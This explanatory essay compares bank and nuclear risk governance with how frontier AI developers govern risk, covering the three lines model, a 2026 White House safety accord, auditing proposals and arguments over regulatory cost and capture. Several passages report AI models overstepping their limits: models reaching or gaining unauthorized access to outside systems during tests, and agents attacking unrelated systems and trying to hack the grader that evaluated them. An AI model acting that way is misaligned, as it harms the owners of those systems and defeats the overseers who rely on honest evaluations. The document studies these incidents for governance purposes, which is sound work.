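# Regulated-Industry Risk Governance in Fast-Moving AI Companies

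## How banks and utilities govern risk, and how AI developers differ

Risk governance is the set of roles, committees, rules and reporting lines by which an organization decides which risks to take and who may block them. Banks and electric utilities have unusually elaborate risk governance, which governments pressed them to build, often after serious failures. US regulators tightened bank governance after the 2008 financial crisis and nuclear oversight after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. AI developers, meaning here the companies and laboratories that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, grew up without comparable pressure. Whether they should copy the banks depends a good deal on how the banks' arrangements work.

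### A new loan inside a bank

Most large banks divide risk management according to the three lines model. Operating teams own the risks they take (the first line), a separate risk function challenges those teams (the second line), and internal audit checks both (the third line). The Institute of Internal Auditors published the best-known version in 2013 and revised it in 2020.

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has written these duties down in some detail. Its "heightened standards" began in 2010 as a supervisory program for large institutions and became formal guidelines in 2014 (OCC, 2025). In adopting the guidelines, the OCC cited the goal of strengthening the financial system from the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking law passed after the crisis. The guidelines apply to banks above an asset threshold. The OCC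 amended them in April 2026. *OCC Heightened Standards*, a summary by the compliance vendor The Art of Service of the text in force that September, still lists the same main duties as the OCC's 2023 edition (OCC, 2023).

Suppose a bank's consumer lending team wants to offer unsecured loans to people with short credit histories, using an automated score to decide each application in minutes. The team is what the OCC calls a front line unit. The term covers any unit that is accountable for a risk and that earns revenue, cuts costs, supports the delivery of products, or supplies technology to units that do any of these. By that definition, most of an AI developer's engineers would work in front line units. The lending team has to assess the risks of the new loans, write down limits it will keep to, and employ enough capable people to do both. It can't pass this responsibility to another department,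 because the chief executive and the board hold the team itself accountable.

The risk function then tests the proposal against the bank's risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk the board says it will accept. The bank's written risk appetite statement should describe how it weighs risks that are hard to quantify. It should also set numerical limits, informed by stress tests, that protect the bank's earnings, capital and liquidity. Suppose the board will tolerate $1 billion of losses on unsecured lending in a severe recession, and the existing credit card business would already lose $850 million in one. The team hopes to lend $2 billion through the new product. If the bank lost a tenth of that, or $200 million, its total losses would be $1.05 billion, which exceeds the limit. The team can shrink the program to $1.5 billion, choose borrowers more carefully, or ask the board to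 accept more risk.

The risk function's power comes from the limits and from its access to the board; the guidelines don't let it veto a product outright. It must tell the chief executive and the board when its view of a material risk differs from the lending team's, and it must tell the board when its view differs from the chief executive's. Because the risk chief may have to go over their own boss's head, the board or its risk committee approves the risk chief's appointment, removal and pay, and no front line executive may oversee the risk function. When the bank sets the lending team's pay, it should take account of problems that the risk function and the auditors have found, and of how quickly the team fixed them.

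At least every quarter after the loans go on sale, the lending team reports to the risk function on whether it is within its limits, and the risk function reports to the board on the bank as a whole. If lending exceeds a limit, the bank needs a procedure for grading the breach's severity, deciding whom to tell (including the OCC), writing down how it will fix the problem, and imposing consequences.

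Internal auditors check whether the lending team and the risk function followed adequate procedures, not whether the loan is a good idea. They also keep an inventory of the bank's material products and processes, trace the root causes of the problems they find, and report to the board's audit committee. At least once a year, auditors or an outside party assess whether the whole framework works. The board oversees all of this. It needs at least two independent directors and, under the guidelines, should "question, challenge, and when necessary, oppose" management.

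The last check is the supervisor, the OCC. It wrote the standards as guidelines, using "should" where a regulation would use "must," but it can enforce them. Under the procedures in its *Safety and Soundness Standards* (2023), the OCC can notify a bank that it has fallen short, request a compliance plan, order the bank to correct the deficiency, and then enforce that order.

A bank applies this system to all of its risks together, a practice called enterprise risk management. The whole organization follows one process, usually under a chief risk officer and the board. The OCC lists eight categories of risk: credit, interest rate, liquidity, price, operational, compliance, strategic and reputation. All eight are risks to the bank itself. Harm to customers or the public counts mainly when it leads to a fine, a lawsuit or a scandal. This design is reasonable for banks, because the main danger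 a bank poses to the public is its own collapse. It fits less well where a company could do great damage to outsiders and stay solvent.

### A change at a nuclear plant

Risk governance at nuclear utilities starts with the danger to people outside the company. Under the US rules in force in 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a plant to a particular design. The operator describes that design in a long safety analysis report, where engineers also analyze the accidents the plant must withstand. The operator also runs a quality assurance program under eighteen criteria covering areas such as design, purchasing, testing and record-keeping. Federal inspectors work on site.

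Change control is the part of nuclear regulation that software companies can learn the most from. When engineers at a US nuclear plant want to replace an analog pump controller with a digital one, for example, they must answer eight questions about the change. One is whether it would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident that the plant's safety report already covers. Another is whether it could create a different type of accident. If the answer to any of the eight is yes, the operator needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before making the change. If every answer is no, the operator can go ahead, but must keep a written evaluation and report the change afterwards. This lets the operator change the plant constantly without seeking approval each time, but it works only because the safety report already lists the accidents to check against.

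Grid companies that don't run reactors face similar but less extensive requirements. Under mandatory reliability standards, they must document the configuration of important control systems, authorize and test changes, and undergo outside audits.

### What these arrangements take for granted

All of this depends on conditions that bankers and plant engineers rarely need to state. The product changes slowly enough for someone to review it, and people know roughly how it can fail. They can estimate future risk from a loss history, which is a record of past failures and what they cost. There is a supervisor, and the company earns enough to pay the reviewers.

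AI developers are furthest from meeting the first condition. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, counted four model releases from Google DeepMind in the seven weeks to November 18, 2026. At that rate, Google DeepMind would release about seven models between quarterly risk reports. OpenAI introduced new versions of its flagship models on November 17, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*, so two of the leading developers released models within a day of each other.

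Raw counts of releases exaggerate the pace somewhat. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Google had shipped four of its smaller, cheaper Flash models in 106 days, while the flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, due in June, had still not appeared. A minor update to a small model may deserve no more scrutiny than a changed interest rate on an existing loan. The OCC's quarterly interval is also a minimum, and banks should report more often where risks are large or volatile. In principle, a developer could run the same cycle faster. The harder problem is that a new model may have abilities its makers did not plan and must discover by testing, which is rarely true of a loan.

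Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Risk factors take up about 94 of the filing's more than 300 pages, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), but some of the entries describe open questions more than known hazards. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company told investors it remains unclear when the actions of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) legally bind the organization using it. Anthropic also warned of liabilities that insurance may not cover and of human reviewers who may be unable to keep pace. Its engineers are still writing their list of hazards, whereas a nuclear engineer asking whether a change could cause a new type of accident has a finished list to compare it with.

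AI developers have loss histories for some risks but not others. A bank pricing a new loan can look up decades of defaults on similar ones, and bank capital rules draw on past losses from fraud and system failures. AI developers have comparable numbers for everyday misuse. Anthropic estimated in a filing that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers whom it later found to be violating its usage policies, Nolan reports. The filing also disclosed incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. A handful of incidents like that can show that a failure is possible, but they are very little help in estimating how often it will happen or how bad the worst case would be. For the catastrophes that most worry safety researchers, there are no past cases to draw on.

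AI developers are also lightly supervised. No US agency continuously examines an AI developer's risk function as the OCC does a large bank's, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission some powers to demand documents from makers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models. Anthropic, now a listed company, answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission for the honesty of what it tells investors, not for whether a model is safe to release. Outsiders know even less about a private developer. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's figure at $50 billion. It would be hard for the public to be that wrong about a large US bank's revenue, because the bank files standard financial reports every quarter.

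The biggest change is that the largest AI laboratories can now afford bank-style controls. For years, the obvious objection to such controls was that the laboratories were startups and lacked the money. Anthropic, founded in 2021, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). In November it raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). OpenAI, founded in 2015, also has large revenues, but Landymore puts its operating loss for the latest quarter at $13.5 billion. It could pay for a risk department, though for now the money would come from investors. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a long-established public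 company that already has an audit committee and internal auditors.

For AI developers, staff are scarcer than cash. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, Nolan reports. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley (2026), citing the Financial Times. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, employs more than 300,000. If Anthropic hired 500 risk managers and auditors at $500,000 each per year, they would cost $250 million a year, or about 1.5% of its revenue for a single quarter. But they would equal nearly a tenth of its workforce, and to be useful they would need to understand frontier models well enough to argue with the people who build them.

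The workforce is also very new. Anthropic had roughly 300 employees in December 2023 and around 3,000 in May 2026, according to a profile by Palazzolo in The Information. The May figure may already have been out of date, since it is far below September's. Either way, more than nine in ten of the company's current staff must have joined less than three years ago. Bank governance relies on people who know the procedures and remember why they were written, and a company can't build that experience quickly, however much revenue it has.

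### Four positions

People who accept these facts still disagree about how AI developers should govern risk. Some argue that developers should adopt the structures of regulated industries, including an independent risk function, internal audit and a board that can say no, because companies this large and consequential no longer have a good reason not to. Others would keep controls light because they think committees and sign-offs make a fast-moving company lose time and talent without reliably making its releases safer. A third group would copy research laboratories, where scientists who understand an experiment review its hazards before it begins. Sceptics expect any formal structure to become symbolic, with committees that exist on paper while executives make decisions as they did before.

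## The case for adopting bank-style risk governance

The fullest argument for applying the three lines model to AI developers comes from Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who published it in 2023. He is concerned mainly with harm to society, and much less with lawsuits or bad press for the developer. Bank standards give more weight to harm to the company, so he keeps the banks' division of duties but changes the list of risks.

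### The three lines at an AI laboratory

In a laboratory, the first line would be the research leads, the senior scientists in charge of individual projects. They would look for ways their model could cause harm, test it for dangerous abilities, estimate how likely and how serious each harm is, and build safeguards. One executive, such as the chief technology officer or the chief scientist, would have ultimate responsibility. Schuett advises against sharing that responsibility between two people because doing so dilutes it.

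The second line would be a risk management team under a chief risk officer, along with lawyers and compliance staff. They would supply expertise that the researchers lack and challenge the researchers' work. Many developers already have safety, ethics or policy teams, but Schuett would generally not give them this role because they rarely see risk management as their job. Internal audit, the third line, would check everyone else and report to the board. When Schuett wrote, the big technology companies had internal auditors who often neglected AI's risks to society, and the smaller laboratories usually had no internal auditors.

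One reason bank-style risk governance would make AI safer is that it exposes gaps in responsibility. Some risks have no owner, and others have two owners who each think the other is dealing with them. Suppose a research team tests new models before public release, and a security team protects the company's servers from outsiders. If engineers start using a model inside the company a month before release, it's quite possible that neither team is watching what it does. A company that has to write down an owner for every risk is more likely to notice that this one has none, and internal auditors get a second chance to spot it. Schuett concedes that no public data show how many AI incidents come from gaps of this kind.

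Schuett gives more weight to the problem of risk practices that look sound but don't work. A team may rely on a single list of hazards, or forget that people will deliberately try to get around a safeguard. Internal auditors exist to find such failures. Developers could reply that they already test their most powerful models with great care, and that some of their staff do much the same work as auditors. Schuett accepts the first point only for obvious cases. But those staff mostly have other jobs, and they report to the managers whose work they would be checking.

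Board directors can replace a chief executive or block a partnership, but they work part-time and know mostly what the executives choose to tell them. They need an ally inside the company who doesn't answer to those executives. Outside auditors can help, but they may lack context, the company may not want to show them its secrets, and they see the company only at one point in time.

A recent case at OpenAI shows that directors can miss concerns raised by staff. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a September 2026 New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An independent risk chief or auditor would have given those staff another route to the board, though the board might still not have acted.

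### How good is the evidence?

Schuett admits that the evidence for the three lines model is not very good, having found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The model is widely used, however. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said that their organization followed it. In a 2021 survey of audit chiefs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure for financial institutions was 96%.

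The closest evidence covers only internal audit. One survey asked 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany to compare units they had audited with units they hadn't. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. The sample was small, and the survey measured perceived risk. Other studies link internal audit to stronger internal controls and better fraud detection.

Critics of the model, drawing on years of bank scandals, argue that the first line earns more by taking risks than by avoiding them. The second line is often too close to the first, understands the business less well, and sees only what the first line shows it. With so many people checking, each may relax and trust the others. The extra layers also take time and money. Schuett replies that these faults lie in how companies have set up the model, and that developers should ask how to set it up well.

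This is a fair answer, but it weakens the case. If most of the benefit depends on who fills the posts and how much power they have, a developer can adopt the whole structure and get very little from it. The remaining argument rests on plausibility. A company that makes someone responsible for each risk, and pays someone else to check, will probably miss fewer risks than a company that does neither, but nobody knows how large the effect is.

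Later work has mostly accepted the principle. Robinson and Ginns recommended the three lines model to AI developers in a 2024 report for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical choices, including what to audit. Auditors could examine the model itself, including whether the tests for dangerous capabilities are valid; the systems around it, such as access controls and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft; or governance, including who can override a decision to delay a release.

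A developer could staff the audit team itself, hire an outside firm, or appoint its own audit chief and bring in specialists. The last option looks the most realistic for now, because few people understand both auditing and frontier models, and a developer with expertise in one can get the other from specialists.

### Borrowing from several industries

In AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), risk management researcher Malcolm Murray recommends borrowing from other fields, though he grants that AI is unlike anything on a bank's books. That difference may lead even supporters of the three lines model to doubt that it can handle AI. AI risk changes fast. It often involves an adversary, such as a criminal misusing a model or an AI agent taking actions nobody wanted. It is broad, ranging from harmful images to bioweapons, and much of the harm falls on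 people outside the company. No other single field deals with all four traits at once, but each trait is familiar in at least one field.

Murray looks to cybersecurity for ways to assess adversaries. Analysts there use a method called FAIR to estimate the attacker's abilities and the quality of the defenses separately. Applied to AI, the analysis would cover the model, its tools, its intended and unintended users, and the paths by which harm could occur. Murray's example of breadth is enterprise risk management, which uses independent internal and external auditors. Environmental risk assessment deals with harm to outsiders. Its practitioners combine damage to health, ecosystems and the economy in one assessment, and weight different kinds of evidence differently.

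Murray uses finance as the model for managing fast-changing risks. He rules out nuclear power for this purpose because reactor technology changes slowly, so its risk managers have had little practice at keeping up. A trading desk can lose millions in seconds, so financial institutions put one person in charge of each type of risk, and these people meet regularly as a committee to compare new threats. Murray would have AI developers do the same for areas such as malware, discrimination and national security, which was not standard practice among them in April 2025.

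The comparison with trading is only partly right. Losses on a trading desk mount quickly, but they are familiar, and the bank can use years of price data to set limits in advance. A new AI model may bring a hazard that nobody was responsible for managing the day before. AI companies may also be able to learn more from nuclear plants than Murray allows, since the plants' rules for changes already separate the routine from the unusual. And the four disciplines are hard to combine. An environmental assessment can take years, which is too slow for a team that releases a model every month or two.

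Still, the committee of risk owners would be easy to try. A developer could name a dozen people this week and have them meet the next. Murray also seems right in the broader complaint that developers have written their safety frameworks, the policies that link a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, with little reference to what other industries already know. Developers have also invented new names, such as "red-teaming" and "evaluations," for what risk managers call risk assessment. The names are harmless, and Murray worries more about safeguards that bear little relation to the size of the risk because engineers started from the technology and never worked out who would want to use it and for what.

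### The White House accord

Six large AI companies accepted the outline of this case on September 29, 2026, when their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI of any kind. The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

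The signed page has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." As quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it asks each company for "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It adds that models should not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
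2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

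The clause about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models reached outside systems during tests, Mascellino notes.

The accord gave no dates. The White House published some on December 3, after its AI task force met with the six companies, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have held a meeting of its independent board committee. There is no deadline for auditors to finish an audit.

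The companies will hire their auditors a month before they need to have standards to be audited against, so a developer in a hurry may be tempted to ask its new auditor to help write the standards.

### Comparing the accord with a bank

Each commitment has a fairly close counterpart in the system that the OCC expects of large US banks.

| In the accord | Nearest counterpart in a bank | What the bank has in addition |
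|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models | Front line units assess their own risks | Numerical limits based on the board's risk appetite |
| Internal team | Internal audit, perhaps with some of the risk function's work | A separate risk function that challenges the front line |
| External auditor or evaluator | Yearly assessment of the whole framework by internal auditors or an outside party | Detailed public guidelines to assess the framework against |
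| Independent board committee | Risk and audit committees | Control over the risk chief's appointment, removal and pay |
| Nothing | The OCC | Power to order a correction and enforce the order |

In one respect the accord suits AI developers better than the bank standards would. It names hazards, such as chemical weapons and hacking, that mostly threaten people outside the company. A literal copy of the OCC's eight risk categories would have missed these threats to outsiders.

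The accord lacks an internal risk function like a bank's. It provides for people who run controls and people who check them, but nobody has the specific job of asking whether the remaining danger is acceptable.

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model gives real help to someone trying to make a nerve agent. The monitoring has caught the problem, and both the internal team and the auditor confirm that it worked. The board committee must then make sure that the company fixes any issues, but the company decides what counts as an issue and how much of a fix is enough. None of the four commitments specifies when the company should hold the model back.

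Some companies may fill this gap on their own. The White House's December statement describes the internal team's job as monitoring model safety, which sounds closer to a risk function than the job described in the September text. The board committee's strength will also vary between companies. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg holds most of the voting power and can replace the directors who are supposed to be independent.

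The accord most obviously lacks a supervisor. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, observes that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. The OCC holds banks accountable for ignoring their own risk limits, but an AI developer that ignores the accord has broken its word to the president, who called the agreement "morally binding."

The task force that negotiated the dates, chaired by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, is the nearest thing to a supervisor. It has persuaded six companies to accept deadlines, but the commitments are voluntary. Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If that board got the power to inspect and penalize companies, AI oversight would be much closer to bank supervision.

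Breaking the accord might still carry some legal risk. If a company falsely told the public that it had an independent auditor, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue it for deception, and shareholders might sue. But those cases would punish only the false statement. A company that hired a weak auditor and described the arrangement truthfully would face no penalty under the accord. Trump also didn't seem to have the commission in mind. Duball notes that he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the commission.

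### Critics and the signatories' reply

Most critics of the accord object that it leaves too much to the companies. Wheeler (2026) of the Brookings Institution argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that developers can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves." Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race dynamics that push developers into unsafe decisions.

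The most specific complaint comes from an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord calls for independent assessments without saying who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could keep the promise with a thorough examination and another with a narrow test by a firm that helped design the controls. A customer who saw favorable reports from both could not easily tell the difference. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties to the developer, and a statement in each report of what the assessment left out.

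Desai's complaint is sound, although Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business from stricter rules about who counts as an auditor. US law already bars accounting firms from designing the financial systems of the public companies they audit, for the reason Desai gives. Possible AI audits also vary widely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited duration to continuous checks designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. The accord, as worded, would accept any of them. Even the best outside assessments available in January 2026 lacked features that are standard in older industries, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

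Auditors are starting to adapt to AI. Desai describes a new service from the US accountants' professional body, the AICPA, and a certification company called AIUC that combines a conventional examination of a company's security controls with technical tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter. Conventional auditors know how to test whether a control works and whether the evidence is reliable, but they don't necessarily know how a model behaves under attack. Technical evaluators often have the opposite problem. A good audit of a frontier model needs both kinds of people, with enough access to find problems the developer would prefer to keep hidden.

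Trump defended self-policing by telling reporters the models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to get into them. That may well be true, but it is a problem for the third commitment, which depends on outsiders doing so.

The signatories reply that the accord was never meant to be final. "This is a start," Zuckerberg told reporters after the signing. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The December deadlines partly support this reply, since they gave a page of undated promises a timetable within ten weeks.

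Banking history also supports adoption. The OCC took four years to turn its heightened standards from a supervisory program into formal guidelines, but throughout that time it could already examine banks and order them to change. No US agency has that authority over AI developers, and one is unlikely to get it soon. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that technical progress made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete. If Congress eventually turns the accord into law, the easiest starting text will be the standards that the companies are now writing for themselves.

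## The case that it costs too much and moves too slowly

People who care mainly about innovation and competition see formal risk governance as an expense that large companies can afford and newcomers can't. They are also alarmed that Congress might one day copy the standards six large companies are now writing for themselves, because those companies would then have written the rules for their competitors. Some people who worry about AI catastrophes also want lighter governance, because they think heavy process would occupy the few experts who can make models safer and would slow down careful developers while careless ones carried on.

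### Costs that don't shrink with the company

The economic argument begins with fixed costs. Writing a safety framework takes about as much work at a company with a thousand customers as at one with a hundred million. Anthropic's proposals suggest how much work this might involve. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) asked governments to make frontier developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and disclose the findings. Developers would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Each developer would need at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the company.

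Suppose all this takes 40 people at $500,000 each, or $20 million a year. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the cost would be about 0.03% of its annual revenue at that rate. For a startup with annual revenue of $50 million, it would be 40%.

That comparison is a little unfair, because companies with revenue of $50 million rarely train frontier models. A newcomer that had raised $2 billion to train one would spend 1% of that money each year on compliance, an unwelcome but manageable expense. Fixed costs are a good reason not to put frontier duties on every company that uses AI, and Anthropic's framework would exempt most of those companies. But they are a much weaker reason to exempt the few companies at the frontier.

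Delay is probably the more serious cost for a newcomer. A startup that spends $100 million a month will spend about $140 million during a six-week wait for approval, before its new model earns anything. Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in November, has enough cash to wait. How much review slows releases is an empirical question, but a given delay hurts a company more if it is short of cash.

Companies may also face several sets of rules at once. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares US state bills with foreign and voluntary rules up to June 2026, found that they differ in how they define key terms and whom they cover. A large developer can pay lawyers to work out which definitions it meets in each place, but at a company with two lawyers, that work could take up most of the legal department's time.

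### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, makes the harshest version of the competition argument. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law for frontier developers in November 2026, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Capture happens when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Sacks had been making similar charges since September, when he portrayed the alarm about AI as a political ploy by the major players (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

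Others besides Sacks have noticed who might gain. Writing in the payments trade press, Webster (2026) asked in *AI Has a Frankenstein Dilemma* why the developers' plan favored the frontrunners. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), also gives the critics some support. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage," which for the company in front amounts to keeping its lead.

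Still, some details of the November proposal are hard to reconcile with capture. A company that wanted the law to protect it would normally ask Congress to override state laws and shield compliant companies from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both in passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Under the proposal, states could go further than the federal law in most areas, and a developer that followed every rule would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Anthropic's June framework also includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that developers couldn't choose a lenient one. None of this rules out self-interest. Letting states add their own rules, for instance, makes compliance harder for companies with small legal teams.

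Fear of regulatory capture is also a weak argument for light rules, because the natural remedy for incumbents writing the rules is to have someone else write them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, shares the worry about leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, but thinks Trump is a fool to say that no regulation is needed. Sacks would leave safety up to the developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Fewer outsiders would then have a say in the standards than under Amodei's plan.

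### Why people worried about catastrophe might want less process

People worried about catastrophe care most about how skilled staff spend their time. An assessment of a frontier model is worth reading only if the people who did it understand the model, and those people could be building safeguards instead. Suppose one assessment takes 20 specialists two weeks. At Google DeepMind's recent pace of four releases in seven weeks, assessing every release would occupy about 23 specialists full time. Briefing the board, answering auditors' questions and looking for hazards that aren't on the list would take more time.

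Anthropic's recent staffing changes suggest how scarce such people are. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to security, safeguards and alignment (the work of making models behave as intended), and that more than 100 others are now following. They include several of the most senior people who had been making the models more capable. A company with that much cash presumably would not take its best engineers off its main product if it could easily hire others.

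Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, on its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay freed more staff for security and monitoring, and helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic's own models found many of the issues. We can't tell from the count how many were serious, but it illustrates the preference for engineering over paperwork, since a committee that read quarterly reports would probably have found very few of them. A good internal auditor, however, might have asked much earlier why there were so many.

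Rules can also lock in methods before anyone has had time to improve them. Amodei's September essay argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently in the world. Amodei compares studying their alignment then to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. A detailed testing standard from that year would have dealt mostly with what a chatbot might say. In 2026, according to the same essay, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the grader evaluating them. A developer could have passed every test in a 2023 standard and learned nothing about that danger, and its specialists might still be running those tests because the rule required them.

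This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against the three lines model, which specifies who checks whom and leaves the methods open. A risk chief can drop a useless test as easily as a research lead can, if no regulator requires it.

The objection that careful developers would handicap themselves is harder to answer. Suppose a developer promises to hold back any model it can't show to be safe, and its closest rival makes no such promise. If the careful developer stops for six months, the rival may take the lead and the customers and staff that come with it. The world then gets a similar model a little later from people who took less care, and the careful developer has less influence over what happens next. Demanding near-certainty from one company could therefore increase total risk, even if it makes that company's models safer.

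Forethought, a research organization, tries to avoid this problem in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*. Under its proposal, a developer would work out how fast it could safely advance with its current processes and promise to go no faster. It could break the promise if keeping it would mean falling behind "a demonstrably less cautious competitor." The exception is sensible, but the speed limit may not last long if the developer's own executives decide when the exception applies. Most developers think they are more careful than their rivals, and a company under commercial pressure will find the evidence persuasive. Forethought also recommends a governance structure that would let a developer act in the public interest against its shareholders' wishes, so even this fairly flexible proposal depends on someone with the authority to say no.

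### Bank supervisors cut back on process

Opponents of heavy process can point to the banks' own supervisors. On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) finalized a rule that limits supervisory "lookbacks" and directs examiners to focus on material financial risks, according to *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026). The agencies told banks that examiners would pay less attention to process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*.

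Suppose an examiner finds that a bank's list of its lending products is a year out of date, though the loans themselves are sound. In the past, the examiner might have issued a formal criticism, and the bank might have assigned a team to fix the list. The new rule makes such a criticism harder to justify unless the examiner can connect the outdated list to a material financial risk.

The rule supports the case for lighter process because it comes from the OCC, which also wrote the heightened standards that AI developers would be copying. If the agency with the most experience of enforcing bank governance thinks its examiners spent too much effort on paperwork, a young company has reason to be careful about adopting the whole system. An AI developer has fewer spare experts than a bank, so unnecessary documentation would do it more harm.

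But the banks affected by the rule already have risk functions, auditors and board committees. Under the OCC's guidelines, large banks should still have all of these, so the August rule changes what examiners will criticize more than what a large bank should build. The rule also leaves banks with more of the responsibility for managing risk (Sanneh, 2026, *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*). A bank can take on that responsibility because it has a risk department. An AI developer that cited the rule as a reason not to create one would lack the safeguard that makes lighter supervision tolerable.

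The rule's emphasis on financial risk is also a poor fit for AI. An examiner can set aside a bank's paperwork and look at its capital, bad loans and cash. No equivalent number exists for the chance that a model will help someone make a pathogen. When outsiders can't measure the result directly, they have to rely more on how the company reached its decision, and they need some documents to see that.

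The rule is a recent and disputed policy choice, so it does not prove that less process works better. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the regulators to scrap the limits on examiners, warning that the limits could hinder oversight as AI creates new risks for banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

### One rule for every developer

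The main reply to the handicap argument is to make every developer bear the same burden. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law that would do this. Companies at or near the frontier would assess the risks each time they began training a new model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release, internal use or even training, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Evaluators would also work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei's September essay cites bank supervisors as a precedent for this idea.

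The other two elements deal with speed. Capability thresholds would stop developers from training or deploying stronger models without matching gains in safety and security. A developer with a much more capable new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. The wait is meant to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check them.

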